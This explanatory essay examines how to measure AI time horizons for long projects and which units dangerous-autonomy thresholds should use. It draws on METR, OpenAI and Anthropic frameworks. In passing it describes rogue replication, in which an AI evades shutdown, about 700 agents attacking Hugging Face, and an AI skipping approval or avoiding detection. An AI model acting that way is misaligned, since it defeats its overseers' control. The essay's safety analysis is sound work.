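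The C compiler has more estimates than the other projects. Carlini says only that $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. That would pay for 200 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, so he would have needed more than five weeks. Planned Obsolescence puts the compiler among projects that would take people many weeks or months on their own, and Redwood Research puts it among tasks that would take people months to years.

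A calculation from the number of lines gives a far higher figure. For an average project, COCOMO II estimates the labour as

person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.15

For 100,000 lines this gives 587 person-months, or about 49 person-years. The formula can also be applied to the other two programs of known size:

| Program | Lines of code | COCOMO II (person-months) | Guess (person-months) |
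|---|---|---|---|
| Gotree | 16,000 | 71 | 0.5 to 4 |
| C compiler | 100,000 | 587 | "Many weeks or months" |
| Bun | 535,496 | 4,040 | 36 |

COCOMO's figure for Bun is about 110 times Sumner's guess, and its figure for gotree is 18 to 155 times Epoch AI's. Much of this gap probably arises because COCOMO is meant for developing new software, and its figures include design and managers' time. Someone rebuilding gotree can check every detail against a working copy, and someone translating Bun can follow the old code line by line. The compiler is closer to new development, but Carlini's agents had existing test suites and could compare their results with GCC's. The guesses may also be too low, but only a timed attempt could show how much of the gap that explains.

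Line counts also depend on who writes the code and in which language. Bun's Rust version has about 780,000 lines. Sumner's count for the Zig version leaves out comments, but he doesn't say whether his Rust count does too. Entering the Rust count in COCOMO instead of the Zig count raises the estimate by 54%, though the two versions do almost the same things.

Kwa (2026) runs into a similar problem in a note on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. To work out how much more the researchers were achieving, he has to assume that the code is as good and as concise as before. Even then, eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job.

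Estimators also need to agree on what the human is supposed to produce. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared Carlini's compiler to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. That suggests months of work rather than the 49 person-years estimated by COCOMO. Adamczewski has the impression that Carlini stopped largely on a gut feeling that progress had stalled, or perhaps because he had spent his budget. If the goal had been a compiler as efficient as GCC, a human would have needed far longer, and the AI would not have succeeded.

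### Asking an AI for the human time

Another method is to have AI models read each change to a program and estimate how long a person would have needed to make it. Epoch AI did this for 7,524 accepted pull requests to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Three models estimated the hands-on hours one experienced engineer would need, working alone and without AI. Epoch AI instructed them to leave out meetings and waiting for reviews, assume the engineer already knew the code, and treat the number of lines as only a weak signal of the time needed.

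The models' answers are therefore already close to a single-expert equivalent. Adding them up for a whole project would give an estimate for one person with s close to zero, because the imagined engineer has nothing to learn. The total would leave out any work the team abandoned before it became part of an accepted change.

The three models ranked the changes in almost the same order but disagreed about the hours. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, because they could share errors. In its transcript analysis, METR had only 34 human labels to check an AI judge against. Epoch AI says the judge came within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, but that this check doesn't carry over to Epoch AI's own method, which uses the finished changes instead of transcripts of the work.

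Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time that AI saves, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Sumner, for example, writes that his team at Bun would never have done the translation by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. His three person-years may be a fair estimate of the size of the job, but AI did not save the team three person-years of planned work.

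## Whether a long project is one long task or many short ones

AI systems have rebuilt and translated programs that would take people weeks or years, yet in March 2026 METR put the time horizon of one of the best systems at about 12 hours. One reason may be that these projects consist of many short jobs that hardly depend on each other, so a system that can do each job can complete the whole project, however many hours the jobs add up to.

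### METR's rule for divisible work

METR counts work as a long task only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces. By this rule, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Searching 10 million words of text for a few facts isn't a long task either, because many people could each search a part. METR's example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

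The rule fits Thomas Kwa's note on METR's site, which describes the time horizon in terms of *serial* labour, where each step has to wait for the one before. The maths problems take 1,000 hours of labour, but 1,000 people could finish them in an hour.

Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives another example, which she credits to Tom Cunningham, her colleague at METR. One person might need ten hours to count how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. A team of 300 could take a page each and finish in about a minute.

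An hour of debugging is easy to classify as a single task. Cotra points out that it would go badly if one person wrote a print statement, another read the error message and a third changed the code, because the right next step depends on everything that came before.

A year-long software project is much harder to classify. Five developers can write five parts of a program at once, but the parts aren't independent, because they have to exchange data and a decision about one can force changes in the others. METR's rule doesn't specify how much the parts can depend on each other before they count as one task. An evaluator could therefore count the same project as one task of 2,000 hours or 50 tasks of 40 hours.

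Even in METR's suite, long tasks don't always involve a long series of steps. On AXRP, Rein described a task that involves breaking a modified version of MD5, an older algorithm for turning data into a short code. He thinks it may depend more on expertise than on the number of successive actions, because it requires knowing which published attacks to adapt.

### A group of people and a length of time

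Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, suggested comparing AI systems with people who have limited time. He calls a system a *t-AGI* (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The system has no time limit. A one-minute AGI would have to beat those experts at answering questions about a short text, a one-day AGI at developing a new app, and a one-month AGI at writing a new operating system.

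Ngo extends the idea to teams. A *(t, n)-AGI* beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. The 30 person-months of the example project could be five people working for six months or one person working for 30 months, which are different standards for an AI to meet. Stating both t and n avoids treating people and months as interchangeable, which Brooks criticized.

Ngo's list stops at one year. He thinks a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. He adds that understanding the whole often helps. His example of a longer project is the proof of Fermat's last theorem.

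One commenter objected that they had spent a month or two working out how to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In that time they developed a set of concepts for that one device, and by the end they could immediately list the consequences of a design change that nobody had suggested before. Ngo replied that a month of inventing lidar is a one-month task, so his framework already covers it. His reply answers the objection for a month's work, but some projects might require someone to build up this kind of understanding over several years.

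Another commenter pointed out that gaining expertise, such as training as a surgeon, can take more than a year. This training can't be split among several students, because each surgeon has to learn the whole job.

Ngo and the lidar designer also disagreed about summarising a very long book. The designer counted summarising a 10,000-page book as a month's work that AI might soon manage, partly because the work is easy to divide. Ngo expected AI to need significantly longer to match the quality of an expert's summary, since the expert would explore how ideas across the book relate. Different standards for the result can therefore lead people to disagree about whether a task can be divided.

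### The time a large team needs

Cotra argues that the longer a project takes, the easier it is to divide. Two people could split the work on a simple browser game that takes a day, but the game's rules and graphics keep affecting each other, so one person would probably finish sooner. For a larger program that would take one person a month, different people can write the checkout and the stock-management page, and a written plan starts to be worth the effort. Projects of several person-years nearly always go to teams.

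Cotra suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each. She thinks a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture might be a real year-long task. Ngo used a famous proof to make the opposite point. The two views are compatible if he means a proof that already exists, which mathematicians can divide into smaller results and check one by one. Until someone finds a proof, mathematicians don't know which smaller results it needs.

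Cotra also reports a proposal from a colleague she calls Tom, presumably Cunningham, to measure a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. She calls this *team time*, and the time one person needs alone *solo time*. The two have been very similar for METR's tasks so far, because the longest take about 20 hours. She expects them to diverge rapidly for longer work.

In the example project, solo time is 2,640 to 4,320 focused hours. If extra people could shorten the team's own steps by at most a quarter, those steps would take 13.5 weeks, or about 310 focused hours for someone who worked on them throughout. Solo time would then be 8 to 14 times team time.

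This comparison leaves out the eight weeks of waiting for the experiment and the approval. Calendar time includes them, which is a weakness of the proposal. Testing whether a battery holds its charge for a month takes a month of team time, but it isn't difficult. Anyone who uses team time to measure difficulty should subtract the waiting first.

### How short each person's turn can be

A third way to measure a project came up in a discussion of Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research. Greenblatt thinks the 50% horizon of AI systems on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, and possibly more than 100 times. He tentatively put the horizon on those tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026.

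One reader suspected that much of this gap comes from how easily people could delegate such tasks. Suppose a team has to rebuild a program, given the original and a set of tests. A newcomer with a few days could make progress without understanding the whole program, by picking a failing test, checking how the original behaves, fixing the new version and running the other tests to see whether anything broke. The reader expected a huge team of such people to write code that is hard to maintain and to make many mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover, which is roughly how AI systems fail at this work.

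The reader therefore proposed finding the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could complete the project if each worked on it for only T hours. On this measure, the projects Greenblatt described might have horizons of a few days or a week.

Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely, but added a limit on labour. By his definition, an AI system has a *decomposed time horizon* of T if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for T hours before someone replaces them. The team can use at most about 100 times the labour the task would normally require. Without this limit, a very hard problem could have a short horizon because billions of people could guess until one was right. For the example project, the limit would be about 300,000 focused hours.

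Greenblatt thinks a system with a decomposed horizon of about a week could speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. A system that can match people working in one-week turns may be able to complete projects that would take one person years.

### An online shop and a proof

Suppose one developer could build an online shop in a month, or 167 hours. A large team might spend two days planning, five days writing the parts and three days joining them. Suppose also that a mathematician would need a year, or about 2,000 hours, to prove a hard conjecture. The figures below are invented, and the ones for the proof assume that each failed attempt suggests the next.

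| Measure | Definition | Online shop | Hard proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo time | Hours one person needs alone | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Ngo's (t, n) | Time and team size of the human groups that the AI has to beat | For example, ten developers with two weeks | For example, ten mathematicians with a year |
| Team time | Calendar time a large, well-organised team needs | 10 working days | About 250 working days |
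| Shortest turn | Smallest T at which people who each work T hours can finish within the labour limit | About 8 hours | About three months, or 500 hours |

The proof is 12 times as long as the shop in solo time, 25 times as long in team time, and more than 60 times as long by the shortest turn. A larger shop that took one developer 2,000 hours would match the proof in solo time, but a team could probably still finish the shop much sooner than the proof.

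Ngo's row differs from the others because t and n describe the people an AI has to beat rather than the length of the task. A system that built a better shop than ten developers could in two weeks wouldn't be a (two weeks, ten)-AGI unless it did as well across most cognitive tasks.

The figures for the proof depend heavily on how mathematicians find it. If ten promising approaches are independent of each other, ten people can try them all at once, and team time might fall to a few weeks. If people can think of each approach only after seeing the previous one fail, the work resembles METR's debugging example and extra people save little time. Mathematicians may not know which case applies until someone has found the proof.

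### What a hand-over costs

Suppose each person spends c hours of their turn reading the previous notes and writing new ones. A turn of T hours then produces T − c hours of progress, so a project that one person could finish in W hours takes

total labour = W × T/(T − c)

Four issues in METR's own code suggested that outside contractors might need about 80 minutes to find their way around before working at a maintainer's speed. If c is 80 minutes, eight-hour turns increase the labour by only 20%, from 3,000 hours to 3,600 in the example project. The table shows how many times the usual labour a project takes at different values of c:

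| Time lost per turn (c) | 2-hour turns | 8-hour turns | 40-hour turns | 167-hour turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 7 hours | Never finishes | 8.0 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 160 hours | Never finishes | Never finishes | Never finishes | 24 |

Greenblatt's limit of 100 times the usual labour makes little difference here, because the shortest turn that meets it (T) is only about 1% longer than the time a newcomer needs to take over (c). The lidar designer's ideas took a month or two to develop. If a successor needed 160 hours to absorb them, a project that changed hands every week would never advance.

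The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the notes preserve everything and that c stays constant. In practice, c probably grows with the project, and people may undo earlier work because they don't know the reasons for it.

The research organisation Ought ran relay programming experiments in which each person spent about ten minutes on a problem before someone new took over with only their notes and code. We can't learn much from such short turns about projects that change hands after a day or a week. The reader who proposed measuring T expected only modest slowdowns for the software projects Greenblatt described, compared with much larger ones in earlier thinking about *factored cognition*, solving hard problems through many very short pieces of work. A more useful experiment would give comparable groups the same 40-hour project in turns of two, eight and 40 hours, then compare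 the total labour and the quality of the results.

Ordinary projects provide some evidence about longer turns. People on project 614 in the CESAW records contributed only about 215 hours each on average, but a few of them may have stayed for most of the project and remembered what the others had done.

Times based on human hand-overs could also overstate how hard a project is for AI. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are already extremely good compared with people at picking up a complicated situation from reasonably clear notes, which would make c in the formula much smaller for AI. He sees this as a problem for any measure that compares AI with people, and suggests keeping the usual time horizon but reporting it separately for different kinds of task.

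### When the division is the hard part

Cotra doubts the strongest version of her argument. Even teams that record their goals in detail benefit when everyone has a sense of the larger project. If dividing a six-month project into smaller tasks takes two months, as she guesses, that would be the longest task in the project, and a system that could only do tasks of a few weeks couldn't do it.

If dividing a project into tasks always took a third as long as the project itself, an AI could complete projects three times as long as the tasks it can do in one piece. Its solo-time horizon would triple once and then grow at the same pace as before. For the horizon to grow faster, dividing the project must take a smaller share of the time as projects get longer. This could happen if planners only had to agree on the main parts, and whoever took on each part divided it further. Cotra also points out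 that AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning and documentation than any human team.

More documentation doesn't help if nobody knows what the parts should be. A student could prove each of 20 smaller results without knowing that together they prove the conjecture. Teams of AI agents have had trouble even with small programs that people had already divided for them, such as the invoice calculation in which two agents each knew half of the rounding rule.

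Greenblatt's tests for Redwood Research suggest that it matters a lot whether a project can be done step by step. On an AI research task, the AI system that had done months of useful work on two large software projects made only as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a bit over a week. The task was to improve something people had already optimised well, and the system struggled to find good ideas and decide which to pursue. Greenblatt also thinks some software is much harder to build step by step, including programs that run on many computers at once and those that depend heavily on clever algorithms.

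Greenblatt's estimates also provide a rough test of whether large software tasks are chains of similar short steps. If a system has the same small chance of failing in every hour of work, its chance of finishing a task falls exponentially with the task's length. Its 50% horizon should then be about 6.6 times its 90% horizon (ln(0.5)/ln(0.9)), so a 50% horizon of one year would imply a 90% horizon of almost two months. Greenblatt expects the 90% horizon to be hours or days, even when the 50% horizon is years.

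A commenter who made this calculation suggested that the AI fails on some tasks because they include a difficult step, such as one that requires a new idea or good judgement. Greenblatt agreed that some of the tasks include a part that tends to be hard for AI systems. The length of these projects therefore matters less than whether they include such a part.

### Work that needs other people

Long time horizons are also hard to interpret because most work that takes months involves colleagues, managers or customers. In a note on METR's site, Kwa asks whether a system with a three-year time horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job without feedback. He says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person.

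Feedback can make a long project easier by dividing it into shorter ones. If the owner of the online shop reviews the work every Friday, the developer learns about a mistake within a week of making it. A system that could work well for a week at a time might do this job for years. Without the reviews, a misunderstanding in the first week could spoil months of work.

Other people can also change what the project is. The shop's owner may decide in the third week to sell subscriptions, and the developer then has to work out which finished parts still fit. Passing tests of separate one-week tasks wouldn't show that a system could do this. Employers often use a week's trial to choose someone for a job that lasts years, and this seems to work fairly well with people. AI systems can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs, so their success at short tasks is a less reliable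 sign of success at long ones than a person's is.

### Why solo-time horizons could rise very fast

Cotra imagines AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks. Some could spend their week dividing up a project as managers, while others do the parts and keep records for the systems that take over. If this worked perfectly, no single system would need to work longer than 80 hours, and together they could keep making progress on a project of any size. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog expects this to happen sooner, guessing that most tasks divide into eight-hour pieces, so at some point the horizon would "just go vertical" for well-specified work that doesn't need much computing.

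How fast the solo-time horizon rises depends on how the longest indivisible part grows with the project. The COCOMO formula gives one possibility, since calendar time there grows with labour to the power of 0.38. If the longest part grew at the same rate, doubling the length of the parts an AI can do would multiply the length of the projects it can do by 2^(1/0.38), or about 6.2. The table starts from 20 hours, where solo time and team time are still about equal:

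| Longest indivisible task the AI can do (hours) | Solo-time horizon if nothing divides | If the longest part grows as in COCOMO | If no part takes more than 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 124 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 768 | No limit |
| 160 | 160 | 4,760 | No limit |

Cotra gives a doubling time of 118 days for progress since 2024. At that rate, each row would follow the one above after just under four months. In the COCOMO case, the solo-time horizon would double about every 45 days, even though the AI's ability to do indivisible work was improving no faster than before. In the last column, the horizon would become infinite during a single doubling. COCOMO describes the usual schedule for a project rather than the shortest one a large team could manage, so the middle case is only an illustration.

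Greenblatt expects rapid growth for a different reason. A long project gives a system more chances to make a mistake, but mistakes only add up if nobody corrects them. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of making a mistake each hour, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the project. Its 50% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 hours. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the horizon is about 690 hours, and if it repairs 99 out of 100, about 6,900. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt argues that this is already happening with software that is easy to check, because the systems can keep testing and repairing their work.

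His argument would apply even to a project that is a single chain of steps, as long as the system could recognise its mistakes. Cotra's argument requires a project that can be divided, but someone still needs to notice when the parts don't fit together. Both arguments are strongest for software with good tests and weakest for work like the proof, where a mathematician may follow a wrong idea for months before discovering the problem.

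In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at year-end was 24 hours. By March she expected it to exceed 100 hours on similar software tasks, if anyone could still measure it. She also thought solo-time horizons should start to grow faster than exponentially "about now" if Cunningham's conjecture was true.

METR has little data on how much easier each doubling gets. Kwa points out in a note on METR's site that this assumption alone can move the AI Futures model's forecast for the first "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

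## Which measure a dangerous-autonomy threshold should use

A developer that promises to stop once its AI can complete "a six-month project" could mean six months of one team member's working hours, six months of the whole team's, or six months of calendar time. Developers and evaluators have chosen different units for their thresholds, and none suits every kind of danger.

### The units in existing thresholds

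In November 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or carry out *rogue replication*, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run without people, and evades shutdown. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Its nearly worst-case projection (the 97.5th percentile) of OpenAI's progress over the next six months gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. Its threshold is therefore somewhere above 20 hours of one skilled person's work. The projection covered only OpenAI, but by March 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

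OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures two levels of AI self-improvement in other units. The High level is measured in people. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. One sign of it is that a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the calendar time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. These units may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework was being rewritten in August 2026.

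Anthropic's threshold also uses calendar time. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one year. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes replacing OpenAI's test with a time horizon of two months.

| Threshold | What it counts | Level |
|---|---|---|
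| METR, both dangers | Hours one skilled person needs for a task | Somewhere above 20 hours |
| METR, automated AI research | Researchers' speed compared with no AI | More than 10 times |
| OpenAI, High | People | One extra assistant per researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Calendar time per generation of models | One fifth of the time in 2024 |
| Anthropic, as Rodriguez describes it | Calendar time for a given amount of progress | Two years of progress in one |
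| Critic's replacement for OpenAI's Critical level | Time one skilled person needs for a task | Two months |

These units can give different answers for the same company at the same time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week study of how much AI speeds up the company's work. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Taken literally, the staff estimate exceeds the tenfold speed-up that METR worried about in 2025, while the benchmark figure is just short of Anthropic's own threshold.

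The figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, so it could be far too high. But 12 and 1.9 could both be right. If researchers did their own work 12 times as fast while experiments and other waits took as long as before, an overall speedup of 1.9 would mean that waiting had made up about 48% of the calendar time.

### Focused hours

Focused hours are the best of these units for tracking whether a system can keep a long project on course without help. They leave out meetings, other projects and waits, which depend more on the employer than on the task. They also fit the evidence, because METR's task times come from people working alone. When METR argued that a 20-hour horizon was too short to be dangerous, it could name tasks that a system with that horizon would probably fail at least half the time. One was rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, and another was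 running an AI model on servers so that it keeps working when hardware fails. Such examples help readers judge whether a system that fails at these tasks could run an AI laboratory.

A threshold set in hours means little unless it also names a kind of task. A note on METR's site reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At that ratio, a system with a 16-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes on visual tasks. Work that needs judgement is also harder for AI. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

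Naam makes a similar point about real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, he argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research tasks AI can complete inside these companies. The 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predicted. If he is right, a threshold based on tidy benchmark tasks would trigger too early for automated AI research. It could also trigger too late for a danger that depends mainly on easily checked software work, since Greenblatt thinks horizons on such work are at least 20 times as long as on METR's suite.

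A threshold in hours also needs a success rate. METR expected 80% horizons to be around four times shorter than 50% horizons. If horizons double every four months, AI systems would reach a given number of hours at 80% success about eight months after reaching it at 50%. The right rate depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and needs only one to work has a 99% chance of success even if each attempt has a 5% chance, but a system trying to avoid detection for a year may not get another try if it is caught.

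Focused hours ignore the number of copies of a system, which is their most serious weakness. A time horizon describes one attempt at one task, and it stays the same whether a developer runs one copy or a thousand. By METR's count, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026.

Copies of a system with a 16-hour horizon could finish the example project's 3,000 focused hours of work in about 36 hours, if the work split perfectly into 188 parts of 16 hours each. Suppose a developer gives each part to a separate copy, and each copy works four times as fast as a person, so one round of attempts takes four hours. Half the parts should pass in the first round, and the copies try the rest again. If a test shows which parts have failed and every new attempt has the same even chance of passing, all 188 will pass after about nine rounds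 on average.

Repeated attempts would probably help less than this. In METR's example, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If the same were true here, about 63 of the 188 parts would never pass, however many copies the developer ran. The project's experiment would still take five weeks. But for any work that divides well, an AI developer could complete projects much larger than 16 hours.

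### Person-months

Person-months take account of copies of an AI system, because they add up labour regardless of who supplies it. This makes them useful when the danger depends on the total amount of work. OpenAI's High level works roughly this way. If a company had 1,000 researchers and each gained an assistant, it would gain 1,000 person-months of labour every month. Its research could speed up a lot even if no assistant ever worked on anything longer than a day.

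OpenAI already publishes a figure of this kind. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that its research organisation was using "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor" in mid-August. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a good engineer's day, each researcher would have the equivalent of three assistants. "Agent-workday" could mean either a day of an agent running or a day of human work that the agent replaces. For an agent four times as fast as a person, these differ by a factor of four, and neither definition would show how much of the effort was useful.

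A system could meet a threshold set in person-months by doing work that divides easily into short tasks. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a long task, but at 167 hours per person-month they add up to about six person-months. A system could solve them all without showing that it can plan an experiment, notice in the third month that the data are unsuitable, and change course.

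Person-months also include meetings and slow periods. Suppose another employer holds so many meetings that the example project takes 50 person-months instead of 30. The task is the same, but an AI system whose horizon doubles every four months would reach a threshold of 50 person-months about three months later than a threshold of 30.

Poor estimates would move the date much further. For the translation of Bun, the COCOMO formula gives about 110 times as many person-months as the engineer who ran the project guessed, a difference of almost seven doublings, or 27 months. A developer that wanted a later threshold could choose the formula and cite it as an established method, even though it is meant for new software.

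### Calendar time

Calendar time matters because other people need it to respond to AI. Security teams need days or weeks to repair a weakness, and governments may need months to agree on a rule. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its Critical level. If AI research speeds up enough, new capabilities and risks could appear faster than the company's current oversight can identify and deal with them.

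An evaluation can be out of date by the time anyone reads it, especially if the developer has newer models in use internally. METR says a routine time horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The study at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a horizon that doubles every four months grows by 55% in that time.

But the time people would need for a project is a poor guide to how much warning they would have if an AI system did it. If AI did the example team's own steps ten times as fast, the project would take about ten weeks instead of 26. If it also skipped approval, as a system acting against its developer's wishes presumably would, the project would take 1.8 weeks of work and five weeks of experiment, or just under seven weeks in total. In these two cases, people expecting six months' notice from a "six-month project" would get between a quarter and two-fifths of that.

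OpenAI's test has the opposite problem, because waits could hide a large increase in capability. Suppose a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024 and has to take four weeks for the company to reach the Critical level. The table shows how much faster all other work would have to become if some of the 20 weeks were waits that nobody could shorten:

| Waiting in the original 20 weeks | Speed-up needed in everything else |
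|---|---|
| None | 5 times |
| 2 weeks | 9 times |
| 3 weeks | 17 times |
| 4 weeks or more | No finite speed-up is enough |

If one training run took five weeks, the company would not pass this test even if AI did all of the researchers' work instantly, unless it also shortened the run. OpenAI's framework has a second sign that could cover this case, a research agent better than any human scientist, but that sign isn't measured in time.

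The test, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, would also come late because it requires the faster pace to last for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would go through more than three generations of models before it could declare the threshold crossed. That much progress would have taken 65 weeks at the 2024 pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that OpenAI defines neither "several months" nor what counts as a generational improvement.

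Any threshold for the pace of progress also needs a baseline period. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the older rate, tenfold growth would take log 10/log 3, or about 2.1 years. Horizons were therefore already making about two years of progress in one relative to the years before 2024, but they weren't accelerating relative to a later period of tenfold growth.

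This affects how people read Anthropic's threshold. The company said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading of the November assessment, they had. Both could be right, because the assessment describes October and compares it with March 2024 to October 2025. But according to Rodriguez, METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so its evidence is compatible with either answer.

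### When AI systems would cross each version

If a time horizon is now h hours and doubles every D months, it reaches a threshold of T hours after

months = D × log₂(T/h)

We can set h to 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR considered reliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. For D, METR's original paper discusses a long-run doubling time of about seven months and a more recent one of about four. The whole team's 5,010 paid hours are 313 times h, or 8.3 doublings, which would take about 33 months at four months per doubling.

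The table repeats the calculation for other readings of "a six-month project". The single-expert equivalent is the 2,640 to 4,320 focused hours from the earlier conversion. The 3.6-month column corresponds to tenfold growth a year.

| Reading of the threshold | Hours | Months if D = 3.6 | Months if D = 4 | Months if D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of team time, as working hours | 1,002 | 22 | 24 | 42 |
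| Single-expert equivalent, low end | 2,640 | 27 | 29 | 52 |
| Single-expert equivalent, high end | 4,320 | 29 | 32 | 57 |
| All paid hours of the team | 5,010 | 30 | 33 | 58 |

If the doubling time is four months from May 2026 onward, AI systems would cross the shortest version of the threshold in May 2028 and the longest in February 2029. The nine-month gap comes entirely from the choice of measure.

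This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and the starting point alone is very uncertain. The note on METR's site gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of this interval are 3.5 doublings apart, or 14 months at the same rate. Uncertainty about one model's horizon can therefore move the crossing date by more than the choice between paid hours and team time does.

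The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues uses longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. If horizons kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in May, they would have reached about 49 hours by the date of the update, and the crossing dates would not change. A higher horizon in November would bring those dates forward, and a lower one would delay them, by four months for every factor of two.

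The formula treats each doubling as an equal step. Fithian's results support this for tasks longer than about 30 minutes, but none of the tasks he studied came close to 5,000 hours. He recommends checking the relation again as benchmarks add longer tasks.

Solo and team horizons may also grow at different rates. The table applies one doubling time to both, but a system that can coordinate copies of itself might reach long solo times much sooner. If a project's longest indivisible part grew only as fast as calendar time does in COCOMO, AI systems would reach the single-expert equivalent after 12 to 13 months instead of 29 to 32. They could then complete work that would take one expert more than two years before they could do an indivisible task of 1,002 hours.

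There is also reason to expect later dates. *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of the fast recent growth to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success on tasks. Developers could quickly increase the share of their computing used for it while that share was small. The post forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once the share is sizable. With a doubling time of seven months, the team's paid hours would be almost five years away instead of less than three.

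Dates based on public models would be too late for a threshold that applies inside a company. METR's 2025 projection allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had a similar model in use 60 days before its release. The same allowance would make every date in the table two months earlier. METR later learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training had ended between July and October 2026.

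### What a clear threshold would state

Each choice that a developer leaves open can change the date by months. The table uses the example project and a four-month doubling time:

| What the threshold leaves open | Reading that AI crosses sooner | Reading that AI crosses later | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people | One team member's paid time | All five members' paid time | 9 |
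| Which of their hours | Focused | Paid | 3 |
| Whose hours | A newcomer's | Someone's who knows the project | 0 to 17 |
| Which waits count | None on the critical path (18 weeks) | Experiment and approval (26 weeks) | 2 |
| What a month is | 167 working hours | 730 hours by the clock | 9 |
| How often the AI has to succeed | 50% of attempts | 80% of attempts | 8 |

The range for whose hours to count is so wide because the gap METR found between contractors and people who knew the code could be either a multiplier, which would grow with the project, or a fixed hour or so, which would hardly matter on a long one.

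Using the example project as a guide, a developer could promise to stop when a system succeeds in half of its attempts at projects that meet two conditions. The first is that one competent newcomer would need 2,640 focused hours, not counting time spent waiting for experiments, approvals or replies. The second is that even a large, well-organised team would need at least three months of working time. The second condition rules out collections of small jobs like the 1,000 maths problems, and it matters more than the exact number of hours.

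The promise would still not cover a large number of less capable copies, so it needs a separate limit on how much the AI runs. The human-equivalent labour that a group of copies can attempt is

human hours = copies × running hours × speed compared with a person

Four copies that run for a week at four times human speed can attempt 4 × 168 × 4 = 2,688 hours of work, almost as much as the whole example project. Developers routinely run far more than four copies, so a sensible limit would trigger extra review rather than forbid the work.

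A dangerous-autonomy threshold should limit the number of copies and the running time separately. A limit on total hours would treat one copy running for 100 days the same as 100 copies running for a day, because both use 2,400 hours. People would have more than three months to notice a problem with the single copy, but only a day with the hundred. However, the single copy could build on its own results for much longer.

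A developer can count copies and running hours without timing any people. Finding out what the copies are doing takes more resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

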